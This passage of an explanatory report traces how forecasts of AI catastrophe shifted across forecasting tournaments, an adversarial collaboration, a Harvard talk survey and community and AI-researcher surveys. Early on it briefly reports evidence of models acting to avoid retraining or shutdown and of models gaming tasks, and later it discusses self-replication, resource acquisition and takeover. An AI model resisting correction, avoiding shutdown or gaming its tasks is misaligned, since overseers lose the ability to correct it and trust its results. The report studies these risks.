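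Later in 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave similar reasons for going faster in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. They wrote that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and that their own timelines had shortened because of AI agents that write software, the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue, and their daily use of AI. The other main reason was that the organization expected new money. Safety groups would need time to hire and plan, so a grant now was worth more than the same grant two years later. None of these reasons requires a higher estimate of how dangerous transformative AI will be once it exists.

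Some of the evidence the leaders cited does concern danger. Berger pointed to signs that leading models sometimes act strategically to avoid being retrained or switched off, which he called suggestive but not conclusive. He and Oehlsen also mentioned models that find ways to score well on a task without doing what the designers wanted. Such evidence could raise both conditional and unconditional estimates. But Berger still thought the most likely results of AI progress were "profoundly positive", much as Karnofsky had in 2016.

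Berger and Oehlsen mentioned the 2023 contest only once, as an example of supporting people who disagreed with them. They said that its top prize had gone to the Forecasting Research Institute, though Schukraft had announced that award as separate from the contest. They wrote that the institute's paper had "strongly challenged our thinking at the time", but they didn't say whether it had changed their estimates.

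## Experiments in which skeptics and worried experts argued

The research that Berger and Oehlsen said had challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its organizers, at the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to see whether people who disagreed about the danger would change their estimates if they argued for months and could earn money by being persuasive. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

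### The tournament of 2022

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts worked on AI, 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the rest specialized in biological, nuclear or climate risks. About 42% of the experts said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that discussed the questions and wrote up their reasons. There were four stages, and the superforecasters and experts argued with each other only in the later ones. Everyone could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

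The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what others would forecast. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Participants who wanted the money therefore had to understand the other side and had a reason to try to persuade it.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
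|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

Neither AI question covers a takeover that leaves most people alive, so the experts' 3% is not directly comparable with Ord's 10%. Some of the experts may have agreed with Ord about the larger category that includes such takeovers.

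Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.0001%, and the 95th was 37%. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what to do. When the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

Some of the superforecasters' optimism came from their AI timelines. In a separate survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI or transformative AI existed by 2070. But 1% is only a third of the experts' estimate, which made no such assumption, so most of the disagreement would have remained if the superforecasters had become certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else.

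The survey also shows that these small estimates are unstable. The superforecasters' median for the same event was 0.38% in the tournament itself and 0.225% in the survey, so a later change of that size wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had been persuaded.

### Why so few people moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not bring the two sides materially closer. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and feel freer to do so when nobody can embarrass them by checking the forecast. They say this would explain the result better than assuming that participants weighed the evidence as probability theory recommends. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near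 future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

That evidence fits their explanation, but it fits others too. An unbiased forecaster who thinks the danger will begin only when AI surpasses people, perhaps in the 2040s, would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain this way.

Several participants blamed the format. One superforecaster thought the discussion was moderately productive for a couple of weeks, then reached sharply diminishing returns, though it lasted nearly three months. The organizers spread it over 59 questions, but he would have preferred to concentrate on a few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Others said that replies took a week or more to arrive, that most of their teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames,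 and that people were worn out by the time the experts and superforecasters met. About half of the experts (51%) and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

Participants also complained about the arguments themselves. The same superforecaster found that many of his colleagues took recent AI progress for another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. Another participant, on the skeptical side, complained that most of the worried camp knew machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with substantial critiques such as Quintin Pope's.

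If these accounts are right, many participants never properly considered the best arguments against their own view. The tournament would then be good evidence that long comment threads don't persuade people, but weaker evidence about the arguments themselves.

The organizers also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Disagreement about AI may partly reflect a more general disagreement about how fragile the world is. Critiques of instrumental convergence or counting arguments would do little to resolve that general disagreement.

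### Published estimates as a ceiling

The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates or surveys. Four gave 5%, and the others gave 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%, the same figure that *Critical Review of The Precipice* reached. None was above 10%, although Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10% the month before the tournament began.

One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others had treated Ord's 10% and Carlsmith's similar estimate as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to seem crazier than that. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's method and put in their own numbers. If people did treat these estimates as an upper limit, the experts' median could be too low. But a skeptic could complain that a list with four 5% figures pulled up the estimates of people who would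 otherwise have said 0.01%.

Such effects can be very large. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought this probably mattered less in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities.

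The superforecasters' final median was less than a tenth of the most common figure on the list, so they can't all have stayed near that figure. At least one forecaster in twenty gave 37% or more, so not everyone stayed under the ceiling either. The suggestion is plausible for forecasters whose estimates fell in between, but it rests on a few participants' impressions. The organizers didn't test it by giving the list to only some participants.

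The participant who gave 22% later wrote that his estimate was probably in the 30s, and that seeing the tournament's results had hardly affected it.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

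Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, which addresses some of the complaints about the tournament.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
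| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

How much the groups converged depends on the measure. The gap between their estimates shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. But a one-point change is much larger relative to an estimate of 0.1% than to one of 25%. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. On a scale where each doubling of the odds counts equally, the gap shrank by only about 8%.

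Even this overstates the effect of argument, because many participants said that something else had changed their minds. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which came out only weeks before the project started. These three had moved toward the skeptics' more hopeful view of how well society would respond, but because of the news rather than the skeptics' arguments.

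The definition of existential catastrophe was unusually strict. Short of extinction, it required either that the world economy stay below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, or that the population stay below one million for as long. A reader objected that an AI takeover would not count, because it would probably bring a booming economy and leave some humans alive. When the organizers asked instead about more than 60% of people dying within five years, the median estimate was 32% among the worried experts and 1% among the skeptics. The skeptics' estimate was eight times as high as it had been under the strict definition, but the two groups still disagreed greatly.

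### What the two sides disagreed about

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. On this measure, different timelines explain none of the gap between their estimates of catastrophe. Combined with the groups' final estimates, these figures imply that the skeptics put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.13% if such AI arrives, and the concerned group put it at about 23%.

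The two groups did disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

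The skeptics were much more worried about the long run. They put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with the concerned group's 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. Some skeptics also said that even a 1% risk was high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. Like Sempere, they might have had few practical reasons to change their estimates.

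Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%, and if it didn't, the concerned group would become less worried. Even so, the organizers calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

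Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's effects on the economy over the next few years were weak cruxes, meaning that news about them would do little to settle the argument. Both the skeptics and the worried experts already expected very capable AI this century, so they would learn little from seeing more progress about whether such AI would be deadly.

The two groups had different ideas about what counts as evidence. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted arguments with many steps, and said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their views. The concerned group gave more weight to theory, and started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, as when humans reached most continents and many large mammals died out. A skeptical critique of each premise in the case for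 worry seems to have had at most a small effect on this group, although it should in principle appeal to people who take theoretical arguments seriously.

### Checking the forecasts against events

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions had resolved by the middle of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported the results for 38 of them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

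The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
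| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. The experts clearly did better, but the questions were not independent tests because they all concerned the same burst of progress.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology. They had expected machines to remove about 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts had also expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, but there they were closer to the truth. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

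A simple rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving trends, where the skeptics' assumption of slow change works well, although it had led them to forecast AI badly.

That doesn't show they were wrong about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. But the accuracy scores included questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so they are a rather rough measure of who understands AI.

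The misses should have moved the superforecasters' timelines. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave it 9%. It is less clear how much the superforecasters' extinction estimates should rise, because even assuming AGI by 2070, they had put the risk at only 1%.

### Forecasts from 2026

The institute has since started a regular panel whose members answer surveys, whereas the tournament's participants spent months trying to persuade one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in universities, industry and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the questions too.

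The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered the same question twice. In the summer of 2025, and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

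The gap between the groups fell by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17, in nine months without an organized debate between them. Most individuals moved by less than a point. The survey can't isolate the cause, though AI progress is an obvious candidate. The groups converged much more than they had during the tournament's months of argument. By 2026 the superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, with medians of 2047 and 2050 if it arrives this century.

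This convergence was about AI's importance, not its danger. The panel's next survey, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, covered danger and used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament: the death of more than 10% of people within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

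If moderate progress carries a moderate risk, an expert with those two estimates should have an overall estimate somewhere between them, which would be lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. The two panels consist of different people, recruited differently, so the lower figure doesn't show that skeptics persuaded experts over those four years. The fivefold difference between the scenarios is more informative, because it shows how far rapid progress alone could raise an expert's overall estimate.

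The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Here the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts, giving it a 70% chance compared with the experts' 62%. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report had also been much closer to him on a serious accident than on existential catastrophe.

### One evening at Harvard

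A smaller study from 2026 found that argument could quickly make people more worried. On 11 March, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

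*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys given before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The question specified no time frame.

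The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven broad ranges and the median could only move in large steps. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
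|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One would expect this pattern if arguments mainly change the minds of people who haven't heard them before. The fall among experts came from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

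The audience was not typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their estimates were already ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so the change may have been short-lived.

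### How far the participants represent effective altruists

The Harvard audience was a general one, and there is no sign that many of its members were effective altruists. The tournament's experts are a better match, since about two in five had been to an effective altruism meetup, but attending a meetup is weak evidence of belonging to the movement. The concerned group in the 2023 collaboration comes closest. Its members were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the community, and their median estimate started at 25%, well above the Future Fund's 15%.

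But the people who recommended the worried participants were looking for those who strongly disagreed with the skeptics. An effective altruist who put the danger at 3% and wasn't sure what to think would have been a poor candidate for either group, though perhaps the easiest to persuade. Eleven people is also a very small sample, so the median can shift by several points if one or two people near the middle change their minds.

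Still, the collaboration is fairly strong evidence that listening to capable skeptics is not enough to bring worried effective altruists round. They listened for a median of 31 hours, and on average most of their disagreement remained. The arguments may have changed their estimates before the experiment began. Someone who had read Garfinkel in 2018 and allowed for his objections would have had little reason to update in 2023, just as the people at Harvard who knew the subject well moved less than the newcomers. Experiments like these measure the effect of hearing the arguments again, which may be much smaller than the effect of hearing them for the first time.

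The skeptics in the collaboration were also mostly outsiders, whereas Garfinkel, Grace and Thorstad were addressing colleagues, some of whom they knew personally. For both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The organizers thought this was probably because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information. If so, a skeptic inside the movement might have more influence than an equally good superforecaster outside it, but neither the tournament nor the collaboration tested that.

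## What community surveys show

In the tournament, the collaboration and the Harvard event studied by Kestin and Soares, the same people answered the same question twice. No survey seems to have asked effective altruists as a whole for the probability of an AI catastrophe before the main critiques and again, in the same words, afterwards. Members have often told surveyors how much priority AI should get, and a few smaller groups have given probabilities.

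The EA Survey, which the research organization Rethink Priorities runs for the movement every year or two, doesn't seem to have asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe. It has included a question about probability on another subject. In 2022, 56% of respondents agreed that ants were more than 10% likely to have experiences such as pain. Surveys of the movement's leaders haven't provided estimates of AI catastrophe either. At the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who help run the movement, a survey of 25 attendees covered topics such as funding, skills and hiring.

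The closest thing to a repeated question comes from the reader surveys of LessWrong, a forum where many early arguments about AI risk appeared. About 63% of respondents in 2023 considered themselves at least partly effective altruists. Respondents estimated the chance that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe that killed more than 90% of people. The median of 493 answers was 65%, which implies a 35% chance of catastrophe. In 2024 the organizer asked instead for the chance of such a catastrophe, and the median of 236 answers was 30%. The mean estimates of catastrophe were closer, at 42% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

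That looks like a slight fall, but the question covers nuclear war, pandemics and everything else as well as AI. The wording also changed, half as many people answered, and both rounds came after most of the critiques. The median date for the "singularity", a period of runaway technological change, was 2040 in both rounds, so there is no sign that readers' timelines moved much either. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a far larger reader survey, with 5,982 responses in 2024, but it seems to have no published series of AI probabilities.

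### Three surveys of people who work on the problem

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They worked at Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and about a dozen similar organizations. The respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, both at any time and within the next 50 years. The definition was broad enough to include misuse, and cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

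Rob Bensinger ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares also works. He reached about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a few other organizations, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research, and how likely the same outcome was because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them wanted or intended (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

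The third survey, from February 2026, went to people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. The organizers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 people agreed to have their answers published.

| Survey | Answers | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
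| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 | The same, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Much worse future from too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Much worse future from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 34% |

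These surveys are weak evidence that alarm rose sharply and then fell slightly. The first two were only nine months apart and drew on several of the same organizations, yet the median rose from 10% to 30%. Bensinger's question about deployers' intentions should have produced a lower number, because it leaves out most misuse.

Bensinger's survey produced higher estimates than the earlier one partly because of who answered. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Those five averaged 80% on the question about deployers' intentions. Without them, the overall average would have been about 35% instead of 40%. The 22 who named a different employer averaged 28%, not far above the earlier survey's 23%.

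Clarke and colleagues' answer format may also have made low estimates look normal. It was a list of probabilities that began at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger instead had respondents fill in their own number. Some of them had trouble with his wording. One put 50% on the question about deployers' intentions, then added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%. Another had tried to find an answer between two readings, one about a ruined future and one about a wonderful future that could have been far better.

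Respondents may have felt social pressure in both directions. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% where they expected many reputable effective altruists to answer 10%. They gave their real numbers anyway, but others may not have. Bensinger warned that people might have given him higher numbers because they knew he was worried.

Four of Bensinger's respondents worked at Open Philanthropy. On the question about deployers' intentions, they gave 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%. Four people are too few to represent the organization, and no later survey seems to report its staff separately. Still, their answers cover almost the same range, 5% to 50%, that the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest reported two years later for a related question. So there was already wide disagreement inside the organization before the critiques of 2022.

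Bensinger's results also contain one hint of a move toward the skeptics. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim very similar to his first question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 researchers he counted (58%) did so. Bensinger thought the lower figure at least partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, a period that includes Garfinkel's talk and interview, but he also thought his prediction might have been too high. Nobody had surveyed those researchers in 2017, so the 2021 result can only be compared with his prediction.

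The 2026 figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they cover every cause of catastrophe, not only AI, and only the period up to 2100. People also disagreed about whether disempowerment was a catastrophe. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. In a separate poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. Some of the 25% may therefore fall outside Ord's definition of existential catastrophe.

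None of the 59 respondents gave an estimate below 5%. Garfinkel's 0.4% for Carlsmith's scenario and the superforecasters' 1% would each have been the lowest by far. That is partly because of who gets invited. One forum reader objected that the guest list favored people who already shared the organizers' outlook, and guessed that this outlook represented perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk. After eight years of internal criticism, many people in leading positions were still very worried, but the survey can't show whether they had once been more worried or what people who had left by then believed.

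### Priority and probability

The EA Survey has covered a related subject since 2015. Respondents rate how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a five-point scale from none to top priority. Global poverty was well ahead at first, but ratings of AI risk have risen steadily since it was added to the list, and by 2024 the two were level. Of the roughly 1,850 people who answered that year, about 70% rated AI a top or near-top priority, and 35% gave it the highest rating, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, the ratings of most causes rose together until 2020 and then diverged. Only AI and animal welfare gained between 2022 and 2024.

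The 2022 survey ran in November and December, just after Grace's list of counterarguments appeared, and the 2024 survey followed most of the other critiques. AI therefore gained priority in the years when the critics were publishing most. That increase would be very hard to explain if they had convinced the average member that the danger was negligible. They could still have convinced members that the danger was a good deal smaller than they had thought, because a priority rating depends on much more than probability.

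In 2022, 66% of respondents said they were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact, and those people tended to rate AI higher as a priority. Someone with that outlook could lower their estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 2% and still call AI the top priority, so the survey would not show the change. Priority ratings, like Coefficient Giving's spending, also depend on timelines, the usefulness of extra money and the urgency of other causes.

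Shorter timelines may explain AI's rise. As one reader of the results pointed out, someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it without considering people who won't be born for another century. Growing concern for future generations doesn't explain the rise, because average agreement that effects on the very long-term future matter most fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024.

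The 2026 summit survey shows that a group can see a substantial risk of AI catastrophe without making work on misaligned AI a spending priority. Respondents' median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 25%, yet on average they leaned slightly toward spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2, much less, to +2, much more). They were much more supportive of spending to prevent people from using AI to seize power (+0.78). Only 15% picked technical AI safety research as one of the fields most in need of significantly more resources.

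The attendees were asked how to spend the next dollar, and many seem to have thought that misalignment already got a reasonable share. Some may also have understood the question differently from others. With a fixed budget, spending more on one priority means spending less on another, but a respondent who imagined a growing budget could have favored more spending on all of them. The lean against misalignment came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner wanted to spend more on misalignment. Anyone who saw only these priorities might have concluded that the field's leaders had stopped worrying about the scenario Carlsmith described.

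The EA Survey has sometimes included questions about how individuals' priorities changed, which are more informative than a change in the average. According to Rethink Charity's report on the 2019 survey, 42% of respondents had changed the cause they focused on since joining the movement. Of those, 54% had moved toward the long-term future and existential risk, and 57% had moved away from global poverty. Many people therefore switched toward causes like AI after joining, rather than arriving with that view. But these changes came before most of the critiques, and they concern which cause people prioritized, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The results would also exclude people who switched and then left the movement.

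### AI researchers as a comparison group

AI researchers outside the movement are a useful comparison, because they saw the same capability news as effective altruists but most of them never read the internal critiques. The best series comes from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, keeping almost all of the questions the same. For one question, respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the group calls high-level machine intelligence. They then estimate how likely the long-run result is to be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example.

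| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | about 700 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The 2023 round took place in October, fourteen months after the previous one, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between. AI Impacts reports that the expected arrival of human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, depending on how the question defined it. The shift was thirteen years for high-level machine intelligence, but the median risk estimate didn't change.

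A lot of capability news can shorten a group's timelines without changing its typical estimate of the danger, because the question asks for a conditional estimate and sets no deadline.

The 5% figure is imprecise, however. In 2022 AI Impacts added two questions that explicitly mentioned extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% for AI causing this in any way and 10% for the narrower case in which people fail to control AI, even though the narrower case can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people had answered the two questions, and the middle of the distribution lay close to the boundary between two popular round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could double the median. In 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three versions of the extinction question again produced medians of either 5% or 10%. If the median in a community survey rose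 from 5% to 10%, the change might reflect only a small difference between the groups of people who responded.

The averages are higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high estimates. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, lists an average of 14% for 2022 and averages of 14% to 19.4% across the 2023 questions. DailyAI, a news site, reports that 38% to 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Ord's estimate of one in ten was therefore not unusual among AI researchers, though the typical researcher gave half that.

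Critics of the survey doubt that the respondents were typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought they assumed the perspective of people worried about existential risk. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven answered. If others declined for the same reason as Dietterich, the true median could be below 5%. Among those who did take part, at least 95% answered each type of question that mentioned extinction.

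This kind of bias would distort the trend less if the same kinds of people declined each time. But the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022, so the group surveyed changed here too. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and has said the results are coming soon.

Nobody measured effective altruists' estimates in both 2022 and 2023, so it is unknown whether they fell while the researchers' median stayed at 5%. Such a fall would have suggested that something inside the movement, perhaps the critiques, was responsible.

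The gap between the estimates of AI risk specialists and technical researchers is old. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed people with some claim to expertise in AI between 2012 and 2014. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) summarizes their results, putting the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20% according to respondents in philosophy of AI and other speculative fields, and around 7% according to those in ordinary technical research. The surveys of 2021 to 2026 found medians of 20% to 30% among people who work on AI risk and 5% or 10% among AI researchers. The questions differ too much for exact comparison, but the surveys show no sign that a decade of argument has narrowed the gap.

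### People who join and people who leave

A community's average estimate can also change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose six members of a ten-person group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and the other four put it at 30%. If two of the less worried members leave and two newcomers who put it at 30% replace them, the group's average rises from 15% to 20%.

| | Members at 5% | Members at 30% | Mean | Median |
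|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 4 | 15% | 5% |
| After | 4 | 6 | 20% | 30% |

The mean has risen by a third and the median is six times as high, even though no one who stayed in the group changed their estimate. Turnover can also hide a real change. If critics had persuaded all eight remaining members to cut their estimates by a fifth, to 4% or 24%, the mean would still have risen, from 15% to about 17%.

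A change in the makeup of respondents has probably affected the EA Survey's results. The share who called themselves highly or considerably engaged with the movement rose from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. Moss and Schmiess, who wrote up an earlier round, found that more engaged respondents were more supportive of longtermist causes, and later surveys found the same for AI in particular. The growing share of engaged respondents would therefore have raised AI's average rating by itself. But AI's rating also rose within both the more engaged and less engaged groups over those years, so engagement can't explain the whole increase.

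Engagement depends partly on which jobs are available. Forum readers pointed out that the movement's main career service had steered people toward AI safety for years and that its job board had filled up with AI positions. Someone who works on AI safety is likely to take a job that counts as part of the movement, while someone equally committed to global health may take one at an ordinary charity or government agency, where surveys of the movement no longer reach them. Another reader complained that the organizers of leaders' meetings had rarely invited people who promoted global health. Each of these patterns makes the people surveyors can reach more worried about AI on average, even if no argument has changed anyone's mind.

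There is much less evidence about who leaves the community. Rethink Priorities surveyed the community between December 2023 and January 2024, about a year after FTX collapsed. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the survey found that satisfaction was falling and disengagement was growing, and complaints included too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. If the people who complained about AI also thought catastrophe unlikely, and were more likely to leave, the average estimate of the risk among those who stayed would have gone up.

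Both of those are guesses, though. A person can dislike the emphasis on AI because they care more about animals or poverty, and still think the danger is real. The survey also depended on people who were close enough to the movement to answer it, so it would have missed many who had already left. Some departures would have lowered the average estimate. One reader counted MIRI and the campaigners for a pause in AI development among the groups that differed from the summit's main outlook, and their members include some of the people most worried about AI. If they have drifted away from effective altruism, their high estimates would no longer count toward the average.

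Tracking the same people across surveys would help distinguish changes in their views from changes in who responds. Some of this is already possible with the LessWrong survey, because respondents can enter a key that links their answers to those from earlier years, and 52% of 2024 respondents had taken a previous survey. Nobody seems to have published how those people's estimates of catastrophe changed.

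## Other people who published changing estimates

Surveys rarely follow the same people between rounds, but some people have published their own estimates more than once and explained the changes. Many of these estimates are harder to compare than they look because the definition or the deadline changed too.

### Eli Lifland

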